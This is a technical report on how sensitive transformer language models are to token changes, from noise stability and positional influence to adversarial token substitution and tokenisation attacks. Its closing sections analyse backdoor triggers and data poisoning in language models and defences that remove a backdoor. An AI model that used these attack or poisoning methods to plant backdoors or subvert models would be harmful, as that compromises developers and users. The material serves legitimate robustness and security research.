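Whether a token can dominate at a given length therefore depends on the size of the scores. Haris and colleagues analyse a random attention layer with much larger scores and find that each position attends to a single token, even before anyone alters the input. Noise then affects the output partly by changing which token each position attends to. A model can also be trained from the start with a rule that makes scores grow with length. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on decoders with one such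 rule, the log n correction of Chiang and Cholak, in which small changes to the input altered the predicted next token considerably more often than with the ordinary softmax.

### Influence by position in pretrained models

Word sensitivity shows how strongly one token could affect a layer, but not how trained models actually divide their dependence among tokens. Haris and colleagues measured this in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on sequences of 256 tokens. (Their appendix names the later Gemma-2-2B.) For each token they computed the gradient of the output with respect to the token's embedding, and averaged its size over many inputs:

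geometric influence of token i = average of |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The paper describes the result as "junta-like" because a small group of tokens had a disproportionate share of the influence. The first and last positions consistently had the most. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs, and none of the models was literally one, since every token had some influence.

Haris and colleagues compare this concentration with Friedgut's junta theorem. They report that only 5 to 10 tokens each have at least a tenth of the total influence, whereas the theorem would allow up to 1,024. The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten inputs that each hold a tenth of it. Since every token had some influence, the limit here is nine. The theorem's limit of 1,024 also excludes nothing, since the sequence has only 256 tokens.

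The figure seems to come from setting the constant K in Friedgut's theorem to 1 and ε to a tenth of I[f], which gives 2¹⁰. But ε there is the share of inputs on which the simpler function may be wrong, not a threshold for influence. The theorem also doesn't count influential coordinates.

The top tokens' share shows that influence is heavily concentrated, regardless of what Friedgut's theorem allows. Five tokens with at least a tenth each have at least half of the total influence, and nine have at least 90 per cent. If influence were spread evenly over 256 tokens, five of them would have about 2 per cent.

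The dependence is also concentrated at particular positions, the first and the last. The measure averages over many texts, so a position scores highly only if it matters in most of them. The last position probably scores highly in part because a decoder predicts the next token from the vector there, which starts as the last token's embedding. For the first position, Haris and colleagues point to *attention sinks*, positions that receive a great deal of attention in most texts.

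The first token of a model's own output can also affect its predictions many tokens later. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changed the opening token of a written chain of reasoning, for example from "First" to "Alright", kept the following text the same, and compared the model's predictions at each later position. The differences peaked intermittently, sometimes more than 50 tokens in. Attention to the first token was also higher at positions with larger differences, but this correlation doesn't establish that attention carried the effect.

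Gradients may miss some important tokens. If a token has attention weight w at some position, the derivative of w with respect to the token's attention score is w(1 − w). At w = 0.999 this is only about 0.001, so a tiny change to the score has almost no effect, although replacing the token could change the output completely.

### The argument for noise stability

Haris and colleagues prefer noise stability to average sensitivity partly because it extends naturally to real-valued inputs such as embeddings. If X and Z are independent Gaussian vectors, the noisy copy of X is ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, and the formula for noise stability in terms of degree has the same form as before.

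Their second reason is that noise stability gives tighter limits on the weight at high degrees. Suppose that f has a total weight of 1 and that noise lowers its stability to 1 − δ. Every unit of weight at degree T or above accounts for at least 1 − ρ^T of that loss, so

weight at degree T or above ≤ δ / (1 − ρ^T)

Average sensitivity gives the limit I[f]/T instead. Haris and colleagues computed both limits for degree 15 and 256 tokens, and they label the results as percentages of the total weight.

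| Model | Limit from average sensitivity | Limit from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 |
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The limit from noise stability is lower for every model, by a factor of two to ten. Both columns are upper limits and the true weights are unknown, so the table shows which limit is tighter but not how close either is to the true weight. The lower limit from noise stability is unsurprising, because it approaches the limit from average sensitivity, I[f]/T, as ρ approaches 1. If ρ can be chosen freely, the limit from noise stability can always be made about as low as the one from average sensitivity, and often lower.

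A low degree does not imply dependence on few tokens, the property Haris and colleagues set out to explain. FIRST, which returns x₁, and the evenly spread function (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n both have all their weight at degree 1, so both have an average sensitivity of 1 and a noise stability of ρ. Neither measure distinguishes a function of one token from a function that uses all of them equally. The individual influences do, and they originally revealed the concentration.

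Noise stability may still be useful in training. Haris and colleagues added a term that rewards a model for giving similar outputs on an input and a randomly altered copy, which requires one extra pass through the network. On addition modulo 113, a small transformer began to generalise after about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, training with the term reached a high validation accuracy in about 75 per cent fewer iterations.

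### Even sensitivity across positions

The concentration on the first and last positions contrasts with what Vasudeva and colleagues found in RoBERTa classifiers they trained from scratch. Sensitivity in those classifiers was nearly uniform across positions, except at a special token at the start. The first position stands out in both studies. Both also include RoBERTa, so the architecture alone can't explain why their results otherwise differ.

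The difference in tasks matters because the classifiers judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, which can depend on a word in almost any position. Haris and colleagues used models pretrained on large amounts of general text, which had more opportunity to develop fixed patterns such as attention sinks.

The measures also differ. Vasudeva and colleagues counted the labels that changed under heavy noise, whereas a gradient measures how a vanishingly small change affects a continuous output. A position could rank high on one measure and low on the other, because a large disturbance may push an input across a decision boundary even where the gradient is small. Applying both measures to the same model would be the obvious way to separate these explanations, but no one seems to have done so.

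A model whose average sensitivity is equal across positions can also depend strongly on a few tokens in each text. For example, a classifier of 20-token texts might always base its decision on a single word, which is equally likely to be at any position. Averaged over many texts, sensitivity would be the same at every position, even though each decision depends on one token. Averages by position can therefore reveal positional patterns that hold across texts, but not how many words matter in any particular text. Bombari and Mondelli's theorem also applies equally to all positions, guaranteeing that a change with a large effect exists at each one.

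### Models disagree about which words matter

One can find the important words in a prompt by changing each word and observing the response. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, developed a way to do this for models whose internals are not public. Such models often give different responses to the same prompt, so a difference between one response before a change and one after it could be partly or entirely due to chance.

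Their method replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and samples many responses to both versions of the prompt. It turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then compares the two groups by their energy distance:

E = 2·(average distance between the groups) − (average distance within group 1) − (average distance within group 2)

The subtraction removes the variation that occurs anyway. The method averages E over several neighbours and every occurrence of the token, and a statistical test estimates how likely a difference of that size is to arise by chance.

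Rauba and colleagues ranked words by this measure for seven models released by 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.15 between pairs of models and a range from −0.07 to 0.44. A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers suggest that similar models agree more and cite GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but that pair's correlation was 0.14, slightly below the average.

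The weak agreement between the models' word rankings may mean that each model depends on different words, but noise could produce much the same result. In the paper's clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also fluctuated when the researchers drew few samples and stabilized only with more. If two rankings are each mostly noise, their correlation will be low even when the models depend on exactly the same words. Comparing two independent rankings from the same model would show how high a correlation to expect. Without that comparison, the weak agreement is only a reason not to assume that words important to one model are important to another. The method's replacements are also deliberately mild, so a word could matter a great deal and still rank low if its nearest neighbours mean nearly the same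 thing.

### When a strong reaction is correct

Bombari and Mondelli treat high word sensitivity as desirable, unlike most research on robustness. To show why, they put a simple linear classifier on top of each random layer and trained it on film reviews. They then trained it further on one new text X with label y, which is +1 or −1, and tested it on a text X′ that differs from X in one embedding and has the opposite label. If the classifier gave 0 for both texts before the extra training, its output afterwards is

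f(X′) = y · ⟨φ(X′), φ(X)⟩ / ‖φ(X)‖²

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The factor after y differs from 1 by at most the word sensitivity. With a word sensitivity of 0.1, the output on X′ is therefore at least 0.9 in the direction of y, the wrong label. More generally, if the classifier's earlier outputs for the two texts differed by no more than γ, with γ below 2, its squared error on X′ is at least (2 − γ)², minus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. A fully connected random layer gives such a classifier almost no way to learn from X that one changed word reverses the answer.

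With the attention layer, the factor can come close to −1. Bombari and Mondelli did not prove a theorem for this case, but in experiments with 40 and 120 tokens they found changes for which the error on X′ was close to 0, even though the classifier had not told the two texts apart beforehand.

They found those changes by optimisation and assumed that X′ had the opposite label. If X′ had kept the original label, the same response would have been an error and X′ would have been an adversarial example.

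A layer with low word sensitivity doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because training can amplify the small differences that the layer passes on. For the fully connected layer, Bombari and Mondelli bound the effect of one altered token on the trained classifier's output by a constant times √(N/n), where N is the number of training texts and n is the number of tokens in each. With 10,000 training texts of 100 tokens each, the bound is ten times the constant, while the two labels are only 2 apart. The bound offers protection only when each text has many more tokens than there are training texts.

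High sensitivity to one token is not a defect in itself, because some single-word changes, such as "positive" to "negative", should change the output. Rauba and colleagues describe two requests for legal advice. The model's response to one depended mainly on the alleged crime, as it should, while its response to the other depended on the person's name, which was irrelevant. A sensitivity score can identify both words, but someone still has to decide which should affect the response.

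## Random and chosen token changes compared

An attack usually differs from a random test in which tokens it inserts, how many it changes and where. To find out whether a model's average reaction to random changes predicts its vulnerability to attacks, researchers have to keep the number and positions of the changes the same in both. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with six language models in *How Perturbations Propagate*.

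### Why an average can miss a harmful replacement

Suppose that 5 of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary would change a model's output if placed at a certain position. A random replacement there changes the output 0.01 per cent of the time, while an attacker who can try all 50,000 tokens always succeeds. If a developer repaired the model so that none of the five worked, no single replacement at that position could change the output, but the proportion of random replacements that change it would fall by only 0.0001.

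Harmful replacements aren't always rare. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) measured, for each word in the vocabulary, how often a single-word change using it could alter a text classifier's decision. On one dataset, 95 per cent of words could each do this for at least 6.5 per cent of the examples, and the most powerful 0.1 per cent could do it for up to 38.7 per cent. On another dataset, the corresponding figures were 12.4 and 49.4 per cent. Testing random words would have revealed the weakness in these classifiers but understated the effect of the most powerful words.

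The usual attack success rate measures only whether at least one change succeeds on each sentence, so a sentence with five harmful replacements counts the same as one with five thousand.

### Ranking replacements with a gradient

For a text of 128 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, testing every single-token replacement would take about 6.4 million runs of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to rank the replacements with much less computation.

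Let g be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the embedding at position i, and let e(v) be the embedding of token v. If the loss were a linear function of that embedding, replacing the current token xᵢ with v would raise it by

g · (e(v) − e(xᵢ))

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g at every position. Ranking the whole vocabulary then takes one inner product per token. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that computing the effects exactly would require a forward pass for every possible swap.

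The ranking is only an estimate. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an embedding, but replacing a token changes the embedding much more, and the loss may curve over that range. The estimate can also miss a token that already has nearly all the attention, because the gradient there is close to zero. Attacks therefore often use the gradient to shortlist tokens and then test them.

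*HotFlip* uses a beam search to find several changes that work well together, keeping the most promising partly altered texts at each step. According to *White-to-Black* (2019), finding r changes with a beam of K texts takes on the order of K·r forward and backward passes, or about 50 for five changes and a beam of ten.

Ebrahimi and colleagues worked mainly on models that read text character by character, and found that a few changes greatly reduced accuracy. They also adapted the method to whole words, with constraints meant to preserve meaning. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), another survey, notes that one or two changes produced only a few successful examples under strict constraints. Such constraints matter for security because they remove most of the vocabulary from the attacker's list, including many of the harmful tokens.

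### Random tokens at the attacked positions

Chan and colleagues used 300 passages of at least 128 tokens from WikiText-2. They tested the four sizes of GPT-2, released in 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models from 2024. In each passage they selected 5 or 30 per cent of the positions at random. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, ran the model on each, and substituted the one that raised the loss most, or kept the original token if none raised it.

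For each token the attack replaced, the control text had a uniformly random token at the same position. Changing 30 per cent of a text does damage whatever the new tokens are, and some positions matter more than others. The control keeps the number and positions of the changes the same, so any systematic difference comes from the choice of replacement tokens. The random texts estimate the model's average sensitivity at those positions, and the attacked texts give a lower bound on the worst case.

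The loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token.

| Model | 5% random | 5% chosen | 30% random | 30% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 8.41 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 8.35 | 10.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
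| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

The chosen tokens did more damage in every case. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on the unaltered text. At 5 per cent, random tokens raised this loss by 0.89 and chosen tokens raised it by 1.46. At 30 per cent, chosen tokens raised it to slightly above 10.82, the loss of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

Chan and colleagues also had the models continue the original and altered texts. They measured output divergence, which is the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. When 5 per cent of the tokens were changed, divergence was 0.18 in all six models for random changes and 0.24 to 0.26 for chosen ones. At 30 per cent, it was 0.57 to 0.58 for random changes and 0.61 to 0.64 for chosen ones.

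For the smallest GPT-2 at 30 per cent, they compared the internal activations as well. Let A and Ã be the tables of activations at one layer for the original and the altered text, with the mean of each column subtracted. Their measure of similarity is

CKA = ‖AᵀÃ‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖ÃᵀÃ‖)

which is 1 when the two tables are the same. The attack left the activations less similar to the originals than the random tokens did. It also caused a larger increase in their estimated intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring activations vary.

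### How much of the gap comes from the gradient

Chosen token changes have about 1.6 times the effect of random ones, a small advantage compared with the factor of several hundred that an attacker can in principle gain on images. The advantage is small partly because a random token is already a large disturbance, and partly because the attack searched for tokens but not for positions. The true worst case is therefore probably higher.

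The gradient seems to account for little of the gap. Chan and colleagues varied the length of the shortlist for GPT-2 at 30 per cent. With a single candidate, the loss was 8.91, only 0.39 above the random control. It rose to 11.03 with 50 candidates and 11.65 with 100. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from testing many candidates and keeping the worst. The comparison is rough, since an attack with one candidate per position probably makes fewer replacements. A second control that tested 50 random tokens at each position and kept the most harmful would settle the matter. If random candidates did nearly as much damage, harmful tokens would have to be fairly common at these positions.

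The loss is also a doubtful measure of harm. The paper's formula scores each altered text against itself, so the model has to predict the replacement tokens too. An attack can raise the loss just by inserting tokens that are hard to predict, even if they don't affect any other prediction. Output divergence avoids this problem, and it shows a modest gap. At 5 per cent, GPT-2's mean divergence differed by 0.07 between random and chosen changes, while the standard deviation between passages was 0.08 to 0.09.

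None of these altered texts is an adversarial example in the strict sense, since the changes did not have to preserve the meaning. A text with 30 per cent of its tokens replaced is itself harder to continue. The experiment shows that the choice of token matters when the positions are fixed, but it does not show how often a small, harmless-looking change causes a model to make an error.

### Whether the average predicts the worst case across models

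Average sensitivity could still predict vulnerability even if chosen changes did much more damage than random ones. If chosen changes always did 1.6 times the damage, for example, a random test would rank models correctly. A direct test would measure average sensitivity and attack success on many models and correlate the two. Chan and colleagues did not do this, but their results allow a rough version.

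At 5 per cent, the six models rank in the same order under random and chosen changes. This may only reflect how well each model predicts ordinary text, because a model that starts with a lower loss will tend to have a lower loss afterwards. At 30 per cent the two orders differ, with a rank correlation of −0.37, but six models are far too few for that figure to mean much by itself.

The paper reports that Qwen2.5's loss on unaltered text was on average 0.592 lower than GPT-2's. After adjusting for this difference, 30 per cent random replacements raised Qwen2.5's loss by 0.94 more than GPT-2's, while chosen replacements raised it by only 0.06 more. Qwen2.5 therefore appeared clearly more sensitive to random changes but hardly more vulnerable to chosen ones. This evidence is tentative, because losses per token are not strictly comparable between models that split text differently.

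A model's average sensitivity depends on the kind of random change. When Chan and colleagues altered 5 per cent of the characters in a text, GPT-2's output divergence was 0.54, compared with 0.18 when they altered 5 per cent of tokens and 0.13 when they replaced 5 per cent of words with synonyms. Character changes had a larger effect partly because altering 5 per cent of characters damages nearly a quarter of all five-letter words. The ranking of these changes also depends on the measure. At 30 per cent, random tokens raised the loss more than random characters did (8.57 against 7.21) but changed the generated text less (0.58 against 0.88).

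### The layers that react most

The lower similarity inside the attacked GPT-2 might suggest looking for the layers that react most and repairing those. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested this idea with ordinary noise, such as typing errors, scanning errors and words replaced by others that sound the same. They did not use adversarial inputs. For each layer they measured three things:

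- Sensitivity is one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's average activations on the clean and the noisy text.
- Causality is the share of noise-induced errors that disappear when the clean activations replace the noisy ones at that layer.
- Capacity for repair is the gain in accuracy on noisy texts from training a small adapter, a set of extra weights, in a window of about five layers around it.

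In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two models where replacing activations worked reliably, restoring the clean activations helped least in the layers that reacted most. The correlations were between −0.72 and −0.88, but each is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations because neighbouring layers behave alike.

The layers where restoration worked best were not good places for a repair either. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters on noisy school math problems and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

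| Model | First layers | Worst window | Deepest window | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −7.8 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Their explanation is that an adapter also acts on clean inputs. An adapter in an early layer changes everything the later layers receive, and they confirmed that early adapters changed the processing of clean text most. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the layers flagged by the diagnostics are the most damaging places for an adapter. This doesn't quite fit Phi-3.5, where restoration worked best in layers 1 to 8 but the worst window for an adapter was layers 10 to 14.

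An earlier version of the experiment found a 7.3-point gain from a related method. That version cut off answers after 100 tokens and scored unfinished solutions as wrong, which favoured adapters that led to short answers. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lost 3.5 points.

On three kinds of noise that the main experiments had not used, Llama-3-8B's final layer reacted four to five times as strongly as Phi-3.5's, yet Llama-3-8B kept 87 to 90 per cent of its correct answers and Phi-3.5 only 60 to 72 per cent. Internal sensitivity to random changes did not predict which model would make more errors under those changes, so it is unlikely to be a good guide to errors under chosen changes.

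### Attacks on single embedding dimensions

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, looked for weak points at a finer scale, among the individual numbers in a token's embedding. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, let ŷ be the answer it prefers, and let ω be a small shift along one dimension. Their sensitivity score for that dimension is then

FI = (∂ log p(ŷ)/∂ω)² / Σ p(y) · (∂ log p(y)/∂ω)²

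where the sum runs over the possible answers. The denominator measures how much the shift changes the whole set of probabilities. The score therefore stays the same if someone expresses the dimension in different units, which Dai and colleagues regard as its main advantage over plain gradients.

The score therefore can't show how strongly a single dimension affects the probabilities. If one dimension affects every probability ten times as strongly as another, the numerator and the denominator both grow a hundredfold and the score doesn't change. With only two possible answers, the score is (1 − p(ŷ))/p(ŷ) for every dimension that has any effect. With more answers, it measures how concentrated the change is on the preferred answer, but still not how large the change is.

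They tested the score on Pythia models with 70 million to one billion parameters, using four subjects from MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. In each prompt they attacked only the first token's embedding, along the 0.1 per cent of dimensions with the highest scores, which is one or two numbers in models of this size. They repeated the attack using two older measures of sensitivity to choose the dimensions, and choosing them by the new score gave the lowest accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons.

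Most of the margins were small. For the largest model, accuracy after the attack was between 19.5 and 27.0 per cent with the new score and between 20.1 and 27.8 per cent with the others. Random guessing gives 25 per cent. The paper reports neither the models' accuracy without an attack nor the effect of attacking randomly chosen dimensions, so the attack may have had almost no effect on the larger models.

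The experiment on images is more convincing because it includes a baseline. Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, identified actions correctly 81 per cent of the time. When the researchers masked the ten patches with the highest scores, its accuracy fell to 32 per cent. Masking ten patches chosen by the two older measures lowered accuracy only to 66 and 78 per cent. The effect therefore depended heavily on which ten patches were masked, although random patches would have been a useful control here too.

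### The same text split into different tokens

Replacing tokens in a text may also change the correct answer. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, studied an attack that avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged and altering only how it is split into tokens. A tokeniser normally splits a text in one standard way. "Revolution" might be a single token, but the vocabulary may also contain "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", which spell the same word. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and training on the standard split exposes a model to almost none of the others.

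The researchers fine-tuned Llama-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, on questions about letters in words, such as which of four words contains the most b's. It answered 94.0 per cent correctly with the standard split of the text into tokens, 64.2 per cent with a split drawn at random from all possible ones, and 6.1 per cent when an attacker chose the split. The attack began with the standard split and moved step by step to whichever nearby split most favoured a wrong answer over the right one.

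As a defence, Steger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on randomly split texts. In their most thorough variant, *Uniform-K*, every split with a given number of extra cuts is equally likely. With the heaviest splitting, random splits no longer reduced accuracy. Accuracy under attack rose to 69.6 per cent. Training on random splits thus gave a good deal of protection against chosen ones, but an attacker could still make the model fail on about a quarter of the questions, a weakness that a test with random splits would not have revealed.

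The protection depended on which splits the model had trained on. An older method, StochasTok, divides tokens only into pairs that are in the vocabulary, so it cannot produce every possible split. It protected as well as the other methods against an attack that searched close to the standard split. When the attack searched more widely or began from a random split, models trained on a fuller range of splits were more robust. The starting point also mattered in other experiments. A model with 50 million parameters that had trained only on standard tokens kept 7 per cent accuracy on a second letter task when the attack started from the standard split, and 2 per cent when it started from a random one. Every such figure is an upper limit on the accuracy a model would keep against a better search.

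Fine-tuning on random splits did not reduce accuracy on standard tokens, and it adds no computation when the model is run. Pretraining on random splits did worsen performance on ordinary text. For the 50-million-parameter model, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose from 29.8 to 53.1 on ordinary text, though it fell from 474.7 to 30.3 on randomly split text.

Steger and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the output can change. The bound grows like √k when the attacker makes k changes. The proof assumes that each change replaces a token and leaves all the others where they were. Splitting a token moves every later token along by one position, so the proof doesn't cover the attack in the experiments. The bound depends on the training method only through the size of the weights.

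All the attacks were on spelling tasks, where the token split matters most. On six general question sets, random splits lowered the larger Llama-8b's scores by 2 to 7 points, but the researchers did not attack the model on those sets.

### Averaging over altered copies

Averaging a classifier's answers over many randomly altered copies of the input gives a guarantee of robustness, unlike training on random changes. This defence is the text version of randomised smoothing for images. In one simple form, each copy keeps k of the text's n tokens, chosen at random, and hides the rest. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the final answer.

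Suppose an attacker replaces m tokens. A copy is affected only if it includes at least one of them, which happens with probability

Δ = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. All other copies are identical to copies of the original text and receive the same labels. The attack can therefore take at most a share Δ of the votes from the leading label and add at most Δ to another. If the leading label was ahead by more than 2Δ, it still wins, whatever the m new tokens are.

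If each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens, one replaced token affects a tenth of the copies, so a lead of more than 20 percentage points is safe. Five replaced tokens affect 42 per cent of the copies and require a lead of 83 points, and no lead is large enough for seven.

Here, behaviour under random changes does limit the worst case, but only for the combined classifier. A token that always misleads the original classifier still misleads it in every copy that includes the token, though the token can appear in at most a tenth of the copies.

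The method lowers accuracy on clean inputs. For one replaced token, Δ is k/n, so any guarantee requires copies that hide more than half of the text. If each copy of a 100-word review keeps ten words, and the verdict depends on a single word, nine copies in ten lack that word and the other words decide the vote. The method also needs many runs of the model for each answer, to count the votes and to be confident that the lead is not due to chance.

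Better classifiers of incomplete texts would reduce the first of these drawbacks, but one loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A guarantee that covers every one-token change also covers changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing "positive" with "negative" in the instruction about the film review. If a classifier's answer to the first version is guaranteed, it must give the same answer to the second, so one of the two answers is wrong.

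## A backdoor as a Boolean function

If planting a backdoor sharply raised a function's average sensitivity, a bias towards low average sensitivity would make backdoors hard to learn. The calculation below, which is original to this report, gives the exact change in average sensitivity for simple triggers.

### The effect of a fixed pattern

Let f be a balanced Boolean function, one that returns each of its two values on half of all inputs. Suppose the input x includes k bits that f ignores, and an attacker picks a pattern for these bits as the trigger. The backdoored function g returns a fixed value, say 1, when all k bits match the pattern, and f(x) otherwise.

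Flipping a bit that f uses has no effect on g when the trigger is present, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Otherwise, it has the same effect on g as on f. Together, these bits contribute (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)·I[f] to the average sensitivity of g.

Flipping a trigger bit can matter only if the other k − 1 trigger bits already match, which has probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. The flip then switches the output between 1 and f(x), and these differ half the time because f is balanced. Each of the k trigger bits therefore has an influence of 2⁻ᵏ, and the total is

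I[g] = (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)·I[f] + k·2⁻ᵏ = I[f] + (k − I[f]) / 2ᵏ

The backdoor raises average sensitivity only if the trigger has more bits than I[f], the average sensitivity of the original function. Majority on 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8.04. A ten-bit trigger raises this by about 0.002, and a five-bit trigger lowers it by about 0.095. In both cases, anyone who can set the trigger bits can force the output to 1 on every input.

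The backdoor also barely changes maximum sensitivity, raising it from 51 to 52. Majority reaches 51 at strings with 51 bits of one value and 50 of the other, and the backdoored function reaches 52 at strings that also lack exactly one trigger bit.

The backdoor helps an attacker most on lopsided inputs. Changing the majority of an all-zeros string takes 51 flips without the backdoor, but at most ten with the ten-bit trigger. On a random string, completing the trigger takes five flips on average, slightly more than the 4.5 or so that an attacker who can read the string needs to reverse the majority directly. The trigger still has the advantage that the same ten values work on every string.

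A bias towards low average sensitivity therefore does almost nothing to stop a transformer from learning a fixed pattern. But this bias doesn't explain why a transformer would learn the pattern, since a lookup table of the poisoned examples would usually change the average sensitivity even less.

The calculation also assumes uniformly random strings, in which a 20-bit pattern appears by chance about once in a million. An attacker who supplies 100 of 10,000 training examples can put the pattern in one per cent of the training set, about ten thousand times as often. If the correct output for each of these examples is 0 and the attacker labels them 1, a model that ignores the trigger will mismatch all 100 labels. Each poisoned string has a sensitivity of 20, because flipping any trigger bit restores the output to 0 and no other flip changes it. Averaged over this training set, the backdoor raises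 majority's sensitivity by 0.01 × (20 − 8.04), or about 0.12, which is far more than the 0.00001 over uniform strings but still small next to 8.04.

### Parity triggers

The same argument works for any trigger rule T that uses only bits f ignores. If the trigger is present with probability p, then

I[g] = (1 − p)·I[f] + ½·I[T]

where I[T] is the average sensitivity of the rule itself. Suppose the trigger is present when m particular bits contain an odd number of ones. Then p is ½, and every flip of one of those bits adds or removes the trigger, so I[T] = m and

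I[g] = m/2 + I[f]/2

For majority on 101 bits with m = 40, this gives a sensitivity of about 24, three times the original value. The sensitivity keeps growing with m, whereas a fixed pattern adds less sensitivity the longer it is.

Transformers should therefore have trouble learning a parity trigger when m is large. This is an inference from results on parity in general. Transformers learned the parity of four bits out of 40 but failed on five out of 100, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that functions like this have sharp minima if m grows in proportion to the input length.

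This inference needs a qualification, because the trigger is present in half of all inputs and so couldn't serve as a hidden trigger. An attacker could make it rare by also requiring a ten-bit pattern. By the same formula, the backdoor with m = 40 would then add only about 0.02 to majority's average sensitivity. A model would still have to compute a 40-bit parity whenever the pattern appeared, but the average over uniform inputs barely reflects this difficulty. Sensitivity averaged over the training data would reflect it, provided the data included the pattern with both odd and even parities. If the pattern appeared only with odd parity, the model could fit the data by learning the pattern and ignoring the parity.

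### An experiment with secret sums

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports what seems to be the closest test of this inference so far. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and Kaneko compared two trigger rules:

- Under the sparse rule, the trigger is present if the number at one secret position is at least 512.
- Under the dense rule, one multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 1,024. The trigger is present if the remainder is at least 512.

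Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, all released in 2024, on up to 10,000 triggered sequences mixed with ordinary training data. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models when trained on the most data. Accuracy is the average of the share of triggered inputs that activated the backdoor and the share of other inputs that did not. Chance level is 50 per cent.

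| Trigger rule | Accuracy on training sequences | Accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, one position | 90–94% | 86–94% |
| Dense, all 16 positions | 82–87% | 50–51% |

The models memorised many of the dense rule's training examples without learning the rule. Kaneko did not measure sensitivity, but it can be calculated from the rules. Replacing the number at the secret position with a random one changes the sparse rule's output half the time, and replacing any other number never changes it. Under the dense rule, replacing the number at any position with a nonzero weight changes the output half the time. The dense rule is therefore about 16 times as sensitive, so the models' failure to learn it fits the inference.

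The experiment is still weak evidence that sensitivity causes the failure. It tests one position and sixteen, but nothing in between, and computing a weighted sum with a remainder is harder than counting ones. Kaneko also explains the failure differently. Rules with different secret weights are almost uncorrelated, so gradient training gets hardly any indication of which weights are right. Kaneko says gradient training fails on parity for the same reason. Planting parity triggers on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits in the same model would test the role of sensitivity more directly.

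In another experiment, the trigger was present only if the text contained all of k particular strings, with k from 1 to 10. The models needed more examples as k increased. The training data included texts with some of the strings missing, and a model has to check every string to classify those correctly. Average sensitivity over uniform inputs would suggest that longer patterns need fewer examples, since they eventually add less to it.

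### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A rare trigger is hard to notice because it affects few inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, this rarity also lets a defender remove the backdoor without finding it.

In their threat model, an untrusted company supplies a finished model. The company may have built it in any way, as long as it is accurate on average, and may also choose the input x\* on which it wants a particular output. It doesn't control the task, meaning the distribution of inputs and their correct labels. The defender can run the model on any input but doesn't need to see its parameters. Some of the methods also require correctly labelled random examples.

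The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors, and parity is the simplest case. Suppose the correct answer t(x) for an eight-bit string is 1 if its first three bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The supplied model g agrees with t except that it always returns 1 when the last five bits are 10110. The attacker submits

x\* = 110 10110

The correct answer is 0, since the first three bits contain two ones, but the model returns 1. The defender doesn't know about the trigger and never asks the model about x\* itself. Instead, the defender draws a random string u and forms x\* ⊕ u, which has a 1 wherever x\* and u differ:

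u = 100 01001

x\* ⊕ u = 010 11111

The model returns 1 for both u and x\* ⊕ u. For any parity t, t(x\*) is 0 if t(u) and t(x\* ⊕ u) are equal and 1 if they differ. The answers are equal here, so the defender correctly concludes that t(x\*) = 0.

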